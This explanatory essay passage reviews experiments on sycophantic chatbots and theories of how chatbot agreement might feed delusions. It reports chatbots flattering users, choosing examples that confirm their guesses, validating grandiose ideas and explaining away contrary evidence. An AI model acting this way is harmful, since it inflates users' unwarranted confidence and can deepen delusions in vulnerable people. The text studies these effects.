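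Giving a repeated source extra weight can be sensible. If four journalists all choose the same expert, perhaps she is the best person to ask. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, reviews earlier studies and notes that participants often reasoned this way. But that reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth, whose chatbot repeated her theory only because she had typed it.

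More exposure may help people notice the difference between one repeated source and several sources. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, most of which took one side. The posts on that side cited either the same expert or different ones. After four of these posts, confidence had risen by a similar amount in both groups. By ten, it had kept rising for people who saw different experts, but had levelled off without falling for those who saw the same one. The researchers excluded participants who misremembered the single expert as several people, so the result applies to those who knew that the source was the same.

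Repetition can affect belief even when people aren't counting sources. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 2022 study that Connor Desai and colleagues describe, Fazio and colleagues repeated trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. Ratings rose for both true and false statements, mostly within the first five to ten repetitions. Other researchers have found that heavy repetition can make people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them.

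A statement can also have this advantage without being familiar. Weaver and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more inclined to accept statements that rhymed or appeared in an easily readable colour. A chatbot's clear restatement could make Ruth's theory both easier to read and more familiar, and so seem truer to her even if she remembers that it was hers. But the researchers supplied the claims in these experiments, so the results don't measure how much weight people give to their own ideas when a chatbot repeats them.

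## What agreeable chatbots do to confidence and judgement in experiments

Other researchers have asked people to take their own guesses, opinions and quarrels to a chatbot, and varied how readily it agreed with them.

### Three effects that can occur separately

An agreeable chatbot could push Ruth further in the direction she was already leaning, from blaming the ventilation for some of her headaches to blaming it for all of them. It could make her surer of her theory without changing it. Or it could stop her looking for facts that might count against the theory, such as the date the contractors came. Ruth could show any of these effects without the others, though people often talk about them as if they were one.

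Searching less is by definition weaker belief evaluation, because evaluating a belief means checking it. But a stronger opinion or greater confidence may be a reasonable response to a good argument. Either is a sign of poor evaluation when the chatbot has given no evidence to justify it, and researchers can show this only if they know how strong the evidence was.

### A guessing game with a known answer

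In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and feel encouraged. But Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so 8, 10, 12 fitted even though the guess was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have been more useful, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only six of Wason's 29 participants gave the right rule at their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

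Batista and Griffiths, whose mathematical account of sycophancy is described in the previous section, adapted this game for 557 people and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. They changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even", and the chatbot supplied the examples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, typed their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Half finished the study in under five and a half minutes.

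In the versions with instructions for choosing examples, every set followed the real rule, so the chatbot gave no false information. If a participant guessed "goes up by two", one version would show a set that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and another would show one that didn't, such as 2, 8, 14. A third ignored the guess and took sets of even numbers from a random list. The default version had no such instructions.

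| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants who used either one became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. A fifth version praised participants enthusiastically but, like the default, had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% found the rule. The default chatbot could therefore hinder participants without flattering them.

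The sequence 8, 10, 12 is almost no evidence for "goes up by two" when a chatbot has picked it to fit that guess. It would be good evidence if it came from a random list, since few sets of even numbers go up by two. Treating the chatbot's example as if it were that strong is a simple case of overcounted agreement. Participants had typed the guess a minute earlier, so they probably had not forgotten it was theirs.

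The big loss of confidence in the random-list group was mostly justified, since seven in ten people in it still had the wrong rule. More people in that group left before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), but this can't explain the difference between the groups. Even if everyone who left had gained 9.5 points, the random-list group's average would still have fallen by about 46 points.

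Participants may have had some reason to feel encouraged, though. The chatbot was running the quiz, and people expect a quizmaster to hint when a guess is wrong. Ruth can't expect such a hint, because her chatbot doesn't have the correct answer about what is wrong with her office. The task was also abstract, and nobody had any stake in the answer.

### Who was right in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 Americans considered a conflict and a chatbot's verdict on it. In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either took the poster's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed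 it with a chatbot for eight rounds, in a survey that took about 20 minutes.

Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right. Those who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined dilemmas, and 1.04 points higher in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In messages to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got the other replies.

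These are large effects for a single conversation, but they don't show how much of the difference the agreeable chatbot caused. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The first may have made people feel more in the right, the second may have made them feel less so, or both.

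The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Ruth could read her chatbot's reply the same way.

In the experiment with 801 people, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. This is what one would expect if people overcounted the adviser's agreement because they took it for an impartial second opinion. But the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed and didn't control it, so participants may have called a reply objective because it had already convinced them.

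In the same experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was a person trusted the writer more, but there was no clear difference in how much the reply influenced the two groups' judgement. Distrusting chatbots in general may therefore do little to protect Ruth from being influenced by a particular reply.

### Political opinions

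Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), in which a total of 3,285 Americans had short conversations with a chatbot. Some of them talked only about owning cats and dogs, as a neutral comparison. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), 1,083 people in the first experiment discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, one that affirmed their view, or one that questioned it. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

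Participants who talked to the affirming chatbots developed more extreme attitudes and became more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann point out, however, that the standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The changes came from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to agree or disagree.

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's side, while others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is consistent with the number game, in which well-chosen examples were enough to raise confidence. If a company removed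 the compliments from its chatbot but didn't change how it selected facts, users would probably enjoy it less and be misled nearly as much.

A smaller, more recent experiment didn't find the same shift in opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini for up to seven turns per topic. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In separate tests on survey questions, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7%, and the most sycophantic version 89.5%.

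These differences had no clear effect on how often participants changed their opinions. But participants who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. It also used less divisive topics than abortion or gun control, and it counted how often people changed their minds rather than measuring how extreme their views were. The results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, but they give less reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to make its users more extreme.

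### Beginners with mistaken ideas

An agreeable chatbot can do harm by failing to tell users when they are wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair. These programs learn from data to sort cases into two groups, such as people with high and low incomes. Each student wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They worked on one program with a chatbot that supported their ideas whether or not they were correct, and on the other with a chatbot that corrected mistakes.

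Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not reliably better than no improvement.

Before and after each task, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score, which rises when people become surer of things that are true. This score was an estimated 22 points lower after the sycophantic chatbot than after the corrective one, though the gap was much smaller for students who used chatbots heavily. The number of correct beliefs barely differed. The corrective chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one barely changed that confidence. These results support a weaker claim than Bo and colleagues' conclusion that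 sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions.

The corrective chatbot had information that ordinary chatbots lack. A separate program, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to whichever chatbot was answering. No chatbot is given the correct answer about Ruth's headaches, so even one designed to correct her could only tell her what to check.

It is less clear whether agreeable chatbots lead people to misjudge their own abilities. Rathje and colleagues found that after talking to sycophantic chatbots, people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about gun control can't have made them more intelligent, so the increase must be an error. But overrating their general traits doesn't show that they would overestimate their work on a particular task. The students correctly reported more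 improvement after using the corrective chatbot, so they had some idea of how they had done, perhaps because they could see the program's scores.

### Decisions in which advice reduced the gap

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on sycophantic advice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

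The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings who used it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Ten of the 30 decisions showed this convergence at least weakly, and only one showed the reverse. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't reliably push them further apart than having no chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected AI advice to push people apart.

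On average, participants who used the ordinary chatbot were also more confident that they had made the best decision, even though their choices depended less on their first inclination. Anyone who measured only confidence might have concluded that the chatbot had entrenched participants' views. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer.

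These results probably differ from those of the number game because the chatbot supplied some relevant facts and objections that participants often hadn't thought of, along with its supporting arguments. Choices converged more when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. In the number game, a chatbot that showed only fitting examples gave people nothing that could change their minds. Ruth's first conversation was closer to the number game, because every detail the chatbot added supported her theory. She had also worried about her headaches for two months, whereas participants had formed their leanings moments before and may have given them up more easily.

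### Whether users notice and make allowances

People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. They noticed the uncritical agreement as well as the fawning.

People busy with a problem of their own seem to notice much less. When Bo and colleagues asked the 24 students to compare the two chatbots, only seven described a difference related to agreement. Five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting, and twelve noticed none. Some thought they had got worse answers because they had asked worse questions. Yet when the interviewers raised the subject, half of the students could describe real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. So they knew about the problem but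 mostly failed to spot it while a chatbot was agreeing with them.

Agreement can make a chatbot seem fairer. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the live chats about quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and correct for it, which they could do without noticing it in each reply. Frequent users may have learned how much to trust a chatbot's encouragement. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after advice, and Bo and colleagues likewise found less harm among heavy users. But neither team assigned how often people used AI, so frequent users may have differed from other people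 in ways besides their AI use.

Users don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one for respect, trust or satisfaction, but they rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference for sycophancy, but they compared it with a chatbot that condemned the user. These results suggest that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery.

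### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Contradiction can nevertheless change people's minds, even about beliefs that seem hard to shift. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then used facts to argue against their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Cheng and colleagues cite the study as evidence of how persuasive AI can be.

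That chatbot tailored its replies to the user's own statement, as an agreeable chatbot does, but it used the statement to find evidence against the belief. Tailoring therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it can be when the user's words determine which answer the chatbot supports as well as which question it addresses.

These conversations had an advantage over Ruth's because a chatbot can draw on the public record about well-known conspiracy theories, but there is no public record of when the contractors came to her office.

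Disagreeing with users also doesn't necessarily correct them. Much of the dispute over gun control and abortion is about values, so there are no agreed correct answers to show that people who became less certain had improved their judgement. A chatbot that disagreed with everything would presumably make people doubt true beliefs as well as false ones. Even accurate correction can fail. One of Bo and colleagues' students thought a program couldn't be overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data too closely. The corrective chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the advice and afterwards rated the chatbot as less reliable because of it.

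### Searching less, and effects over time

The experiments provide much less evidence that agreeable chatbots make people search less for contrary evidence. In the number game, the chatbot chose every example, so participants could not look for their own. The experiments on quarrels and politics mainly measured opinions, confidence and intentions, not what people read afterwards or whom they asked.

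Bo and colleagues came closer, since they recorded every question students asked the chatbots. The share of questions based on a misconception was about the same with both chatbots, so the sycophantic one didn't make students' questions noticeably more one-sided, at least within 15 minutes. But students said the corrective chatbot was better at helping them consider alternatives.

People may also avoid contrary evidence by choosing whom to ask. Participants in research by Rathje and colleagues tended to pick sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones when given a choice. Even someone who sincerely wants to check a belief may word the question in a way that favours it. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Leung and Urminsky (2025) in which people using search engines entered terms such as "caffeine health risks", although "caffeine health effects" would have given a fuller picture. They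 didn't recognise that their searches were biased. This habit existed before chatbots, so an experiment would need to show that an agreeable chatbot makes it worse. Researchers could give people articles after the conversation and record how many they open that oppose their view.

The experiments with agreeable chatbots were also short. Researchers measured the effects during or right after a session of between a few minutes and an hour and a half. The two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories shows that a belief can stay weaker after one conversation, but it doesn't show that a belief strengthened by agreement would stay stronger. None of the experiments tested weeks of daily conversation about the same idea, in which small increases in confidence might add up or fade between sessions.

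None of the experiments described so far measured source confusion and belief change in the same people. The memory experiments tested whether participants remembered who had contributed an idea, but not whether they had come to believe it more. The agreement experiments measured opinions and confidence, but not whether participants remembered a week later who had raised each point. It is therefore unknown whether people who wrongly credit a chatbot with their own theory become surer of it than people who remember that it was theirs.

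## How delusions form, on the two-factor and predictive-processing accounts

A delusion takes much more than growing surer of an opinion. Researchers have two main accounts, both older than ChatGPT, of what else has to happen. On the two-factor account, one factor brings a strange idea to mind and a second stops the person from rejecting it. On the predictive-processing account, the person gives some information too much weight and other information too little. A chatbot could do harm at different points in the process each account describes.

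### An idea that fits a strange experience

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. The delusion can follow brain damage or accompany psychiatric illness. It is rare, and *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* notes that most reports describe a single patient. Yet Capgras has shaped the study of delusions more than many common delusions have. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay use it to separate the question of what brought the idea to mind from the question of why the patient accepts it despite so much evidence against it.

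The answer to the first question comes from measurements of skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly in response to something that matters to them. Most people respond more strongly to familiar faces than unfamiliar ones. In 1997, Ellis and colleagues found no such difference in five patients with Capgras delusion, although the patients recognised every famous face in the test. Their skin responses were not weak in general, and patients with other kinds of delusion showed the usual difference. A later team got the same result with the faces of a patient's own family. Recognition and emotional response both seem to work in these patients, but the connection between them has failed.

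A man with this problem sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but he doesn't have his usual response to his wife. He should expect that if the woman were a stranger. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abductive inference, which starts from a surprising fact and looks for something that would make it unsurprising. Coltheart and colleagues call such an inference legitimate if the idea would lead one to expect the fact if it were true. The idea can be absurd, because at this stage it is only a candidate for belief. Ruth made an everyday inference of the same kind, since a fault in the ventilation would make her headaches at work unsurprising.

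### Why the patient doesn't reject it

The missing response alone can't explain Capgras delusion. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, also fail to respond more strongly to familiar faces, yet they don't believe in impostors. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that people with Capgras delusion have a second impairment, in evaluating beliefs. They tentatively locate the damage in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the front of the brain.

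Coltheart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other delusions about a single theme. The first factor should differ between delusions, because it determines the content, while the second should always be the same. Two patients who believed that a stranger was looking at them from the mirror had different impairments. One had trouble perceiving faces, so the face in the mirror didn't match his memory of his own. The other treated mirrors as windows and would reach into the glass for an object held over his shoulder, so anyone he saw there would seem to be on the other side of the glass. Other people have either impairment without the delusion. Both patients did badly on tests of right-hemisphere function, as the account predicts, though the tests couldn't show which part of the hemisphere was impaired. For some other delusions, including the belief that one is dead, Coltheart and colleagues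 admit that their explanation is largely speculative.

If belief evaluation is impaired, we might expect patients to believe all sorts of odd things, but most don't. Coltheart and colleagues reply that the impairment is partial. Their best evidence comes from people who, after a stroke, deny that their paralysed left arm is their own. Putting cold water in the left ear activates the right hemisphere and can make this delusion disappear for some hours. A weakened system could therefore still reject an odd idea that occurs only once. The man with Capgras delusion has a harder task, because the missing response prompts the same idea every time he sees his wife.

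Partial impairment could also explain why some delusions come and go. Relatives and clinicians argue with the patient, perhaps asking how an impostor could know so much about his past, and sometimes persuade him to give up the belief. When they stop, his wife's face still produces no response, and the belief returns. Cognitive behavioural therapy may work in a similar way, since the therapist and patient look together for other explanations and test them.

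Brain imaging offers some support for two separate problems. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* repeatedly scanned one patient with a degenerative brain disease and linked the delusion to changes in the right frontal cortex and in a region towards the back of the brain. The paper also describes a study of stroke patients with Capgras and similar delusions. Their injuries were in different places, but all were connected to the same two regions. One is active when people judge familiarity, and the other, in the right frontal cortex, is active when something violates an expectation.

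### Objections to the two-factor account

The argument for a second factor depends heavily on the comparison with only four ventromedial patients. Philip Corlett, who favours a predictive-processing account, has questioned whether the comparison is fair. Part of the dispute is about how broad the patients' deficits were. If they extended far beyond familiar faces, these patients may never have had the specific experience that suggests an impostor, and nobody would need a second factor to explain why they weren't deluded. Ryan McKay defended the two-factor account, and Corlett (2019) accepted that the defence softened some of the criticisms but said he had "not updated" his beliefs about the theory.

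McKay, working within the account, has also criticised one version of it, in which patients can't take in evidence against the delusion. They did take in the missing response, and it is hard to see why they would accept that evidence but not what came later. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* summarises McKay's alternative, in which patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains the evidence and too little to how likely the idea was beforehand.

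The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds against an impostor are a million to one before the man looks at his wife, and that a missing response is a thousand times more likely if he is looking at an impostor than if he is looking at her. By Bayes' rule, the odds after he looks are still a thousand to one against an impostor. If he starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely, the same evidence makes the odds a thousand to one in favor of an impostor.

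Other researchers doubt that there is a second factor. According to McKay's *Delusional Inference*, the psychologist Brendan Maher thought that people with delusions reason normally about abnormal experiences. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* defends a one-factor account as the default and argues that none of the proposed second factors, such as jumping to conclusions, shows that these patients form beliefs pathologically. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, responds to the objection that many of them have frontal brain damage by arguing that a brain abnormality doesn't by itself establish an abnormality in reasoning.

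However, *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* points out that people with phantom limbs or tinnitus have equally compelling experiences without accepting bizarre explanations for them. It describes the second factor as the failure of a rapid, automatic check on whether an idea fits what the person already knows. The comparison seems a good reason to look for a cause besides the experience, but that cause may not be brain damage.

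Coltheart and colleagues allow for this when they discuss a study of ten people who believed that aliens had abducted them. All ten had woken up unable to move, hearing strange sounds and sensing creatures in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which many healthy people experience. Their New Age beliefs may have set the ten apart by making abduction seem less far-fetched. Here the first factor is a common experience and the second is a set of prior beliefs, with no sign of brain damage in either. But if prior beliefs can count as a second factor, one becomes much easier to find in anyone who has a delusion.

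### Predictions, errors and precision

Predictive processing, also known as predictive coding, is a theory of how the whole brain works. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain uses the difference, called a prediction error, to revise the beliefs behind the prediction. Paul Fletcher, Chris Frith and Corlett were among those who first used the theory to explain psychosis. They later reviewed the evidence with others in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018).

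How much an error changes a belief depends on precision, the confidence given to a belief or a signal. Statistically, precision is the inverse of variance, so a belief that allows for a wide range of possibilities has low precision. The new belief is an average of the old belief (the prior) and the signal, weighted by their precisions:

new mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision).

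The precision of the new belief is the sum of the other two.

Suppose Ruth thinks that the ventilation causes 40% of her headaches, with a precision of 1, and the chatbot's reply suggests 60%. If she gives the reply a precision of 4, her new belief is (1 × 40 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 56, four-fifths of the way to the chatbot's figure. If she gives it a precision of 0.25, her new belief is (1 × 40 + 0.25 × 60) / 1.25 = 44, one-fifth of the way. The units of precision are arbitrary because only the ratio of the two precisions affects the result.

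Now suppose the chatbot just repeats her own figure of 40%.

| What the reply suggests | Precision Ruth gives it | Her new belief | Precision of her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 56% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 44% | 1.25 |
| 40% (her own figure) | 4 | 40% | 5 |
| 40% (her own figure) | 0 | 40% | 1 |

In the third row, her belief hasn't moved, but its precision has risen from 1 to 5. If a precision of 1 means she thinks she could easily be wrong by 20 points, a precision of 5 reduces that to about 9. Anyone who asked her only how much she blamed the ventilation would notice no change.

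The change appears when she meets contrary evidence. Suppose an air test suggests that the ventilation causes 10% of her headaches, and she gives the test a precision of 1. Before the chatbot's reply, the test would have lowered her estimate from 40% to 25%, but after the reply it lowers it only to 35%.

The last row shows what she should have done. The chatbot took the figure from her message, so its reply provides no evidence about the ventilation and should have a precision of zero. Giving it a precision of 4 is the same error as overcounting agreement, described in terms of precision.

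The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because every signal with any precision makes the new belief more precise, even a signal that contradicts the old one. In the number game described in the previous section, people became less confident when they saw examples that contradicted their guesses. To reproduce this drop in confidence, a model would have to let people lower their estimate of a belief's precision as well as revise the belief.

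### Weak priors and aberrant salience

In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account, people with psychosis have priors that are too imprecise, sensory signals that are too precise, or both. Small prediction errors that other people would ignore then cause large revisions to their beliefs. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* also describes this imbalance as the core abnormality. Some of the evidence is that people with psychosis tend to be less susceptible to visual illusions, which work because the brain relies on its expectations. They also dampen the sensations caused by their own movements less than other people do, as if they had predicted those sensations poorly.

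An earlier, narrower theory concerns aberrant salience, in which ordinary things seem especially important. Andreas Heinz and Shitij Kapur proposed that too much signalling by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, causes this. A stranger's cough or the number on a passing bus might seem to mean something. On this account, the delusion is the explanation the person arrives at. Drugs that block dopamine do reduce psychotic symptoms, though many patients still have some afterwards. In terms of the formula, aberrant salience resembles giving high precision to signals that deserve very little.

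Aberrant salience also fits the two-factor account. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that it could be the first factor in delusions of reference, in which people think that unrelated events are about them. It would explain why those events seem to need an explanation, but many people would accept the delusional one only if a second factor were also present.

### Disputes about the predictive-processing account

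The canonical account has trouble explaining why delusions persist, because people with imprecise priors should change their minds easily. Sterzer and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several possible explanations. Priors might be weak when a delusion forms and strong once it has set in, which would fit the observation that delusions are often malleable early in psychosis. Priors about simple sensations might be weak while abstract beliefs are strong and shape what the person perceives. Recalling a belief and storing it again might strengthen it, an idea with some support from ketamine experiments. Or the person might come to see other people as unreliable, so their objections have little effect.

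Researchers also disagree about which way the imbalance goes. Some experiments suggest that people who hear voices have unusually strong priors, which make them perceive what they expect. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) describes schizophrenia as giving too much weight to priors and too little to the senses, the opposite of the canonical account. Both accounts could be right about different symptoms, stages of illness or levels of the brain. But a theory that allows for weak and strong priors in the same person can fit almost any result. Sterzer and colleagues accept that an overly flexible theory would be little use, and ask for experiments that could prove theirs wrong. Such experiments are difficult because, according to *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*, researchers have few direct measures of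 the brain processes involved.

Precision also doesn't explain what a delusion is about. It determines how far a belief moves, but not why a man thinks of an impostor rather than, say, a problem with his own feelings. The two-factor account explains this better, at least for Capgras delusion.

The two accounts may be less opposed than they sound. Replying to Corlett in *Explaining Delusions (2)*, Coltheart (2014) said that the first factor generates the prediction error: the man's brain predicts a response to his wife's face, and the response doesn't come. They still disagreed about the right prefrontal cortex. Coltheart connects it with belief evaluation, while Corlett's brain-imaging work connects it with prediction errors. The region in the study of stroke patients, which responds to violated expectations, could support either view. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak priors could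 produce the effects of both factors, by distorting what a person perceives and leaving fewer constraints on how the person explains it. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* argues that the two accounts can be combined.

### A chatbot as the source of the idea

Researchers have applied predictive processing and aberrant salience to chatbots, but nobody seems to have published a paper applying the two-factor account to them. The claims here about chatbots and the two factors are therefore inferences from how the account works in other cases. The nearest precedent is probably research on shared delusions, in which one person adopts another's belief. CCD's *Studying clinical delusions and non-clinical ‘troublesome’ beliefs*, a page from an Australian research centre, mentions that two-factor researchers have also studied shared delusions.

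Most reported cases involve delusions with few or no hallucinations, as Au Yeung and colleagues point out, so they contain no obvious abnormal perception to act as the first factor. The chatbot's replies might fill that role. For example, a man with no training in physics might describe a theory to a chatbot and read in its reply that the theory could change the field. He would expect that sort of reply if the theory really were a breakthrough, so "I have made a breakthrough" is a legitimate abductive inference by the standard of Coltheart and colleagues. Accepting it would still be a mistake, because the chatbot might have praised any theory. The man doesn't need an abnormal brain to have the experience, since the words really are on his screen. The praise also recurs every time he returns to the subject, as the absence of the expected response does in Capgras delusion.

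The belief that a chatbot is conscious could form in a similar way. The chatbot answers questions, remembers what people told it and appears to care, as one would expect of a conscious being. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* connects this responsiveness with aberrant salience, because it invites people to see intentions that, according to the review, the system doesn't have.

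In other cases, the strange experience may come first and the chatbot may supply the explanation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. The case report suggests that the chatbot's grandiose, validating replies made his thoughts and experiences seem more significant, and that he may have formed delusions to make sense of that significance. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, go further and propose that the interaction itself can produce aberrant salience. In Heinz and Kapur's theory, excess dopamine comes first. Hours of excited conversation and lost sleep might have a comparable effect, but neither paper demonstrates this.

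### A chatbot in place of other people's doubts

A chatbot can't damage the prefrontal cortex, so it can't be the second factor in its original sense. But it could deprive someone with weakened belief evaluation of the counterarguments they depend on. One explanation of why Capgras delusion comes and goes is that patients reject the belief when relatives and clinicians argue against it strongly enough, then return to it when the arguing stops. Someone who discusses a suspicion only with an agreeable chatbot may never hear those arguments.

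Psychiatrists have described this loss without using the two-factor account. Olisaeloka and colleagues contrast the corrective comments of family and friends with a chatbot's consistent affirmation. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, note that lonely people may come to rely on a chatbot and so have less contact with anyone who would contradict them. They add that constant validation is the opposite of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which the therapist uses the patient's trust to introduce doubt. Their own explanation uses the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. On that model, a chatbot could also contribute to psychosis by keeping someone awake and agitated.

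A chatbot could also help users answer the doubts that do reach them. If the building manager told Ruth that the contractors came a month after her first headache, and she asked the chatbot about it, the chatbot could suggest that the manager's date might refer to the final inspection and that work often starts earlier. It is reasonable to raise that possibility once. But if the chatbot found a reason to dismiss every objection, her belief evaluation could be working normally and still reach the wrong answer, because she would have been given a reason to discount each piece of evidence against her theory.

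### Too much precision

Morrin and colleagues give the most detailed predictive-processing account. They treat a chatbot's replies as testimony, or statements the user takes as information about the world, and argue that much of that testimony's precision comes from the product's design. A warm manner, a consistent personality and memory for earlier conversations may make a chatbot seem more reliable without making it more accurate. They call such features "dials" because companies can adjust them.

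Some experiments suggest how this could happen. In one, longer answers made users more confident even when the extra text didn't improve accuracy. In another, people followed a chatbot's advice more if they thought it was intelligent, whereas thinking it was conscious mattered less. In a simulation from before modern chatbots, a person had to decide how far to trust an adviser. Advisers whose reliability varied were more likely to produce false beliefs that were held with certainty and hard to correct. A chatbot may be this kind of adviser if it is usually right about factual questions, such as train times, but less reliable when it agrees with someone's theory.

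Morrin and colleagues compare the dials to drugs that affect the mind. They predict that people with high dopamine activity, for instance from some Parkinson's medicines, will become convinced faster when a chatbot is warm, agreeable and remembers a great deal, and that antipsychotic drugs will give some protection. They use the comparison only to generate hypotheses. A chatbot that seems more reliable might not affect the brain as dopamine does, and the few reported cases that involve such medicines may have other explanations.

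The theory also leaves out part of what makes a delusion a clinical problem. Mehta and colleagues note that many people have delusional beliefs, and those who need treatment differ mainly in how convinced, preoccupied and distressed they are. They suggest that chatbots could increase both conviction and preoccupation. Precision corresponds fairly well to conviction, but the formula has no term for how much time someone spends thinking about the belief.

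### What the accounts predict for healthy users

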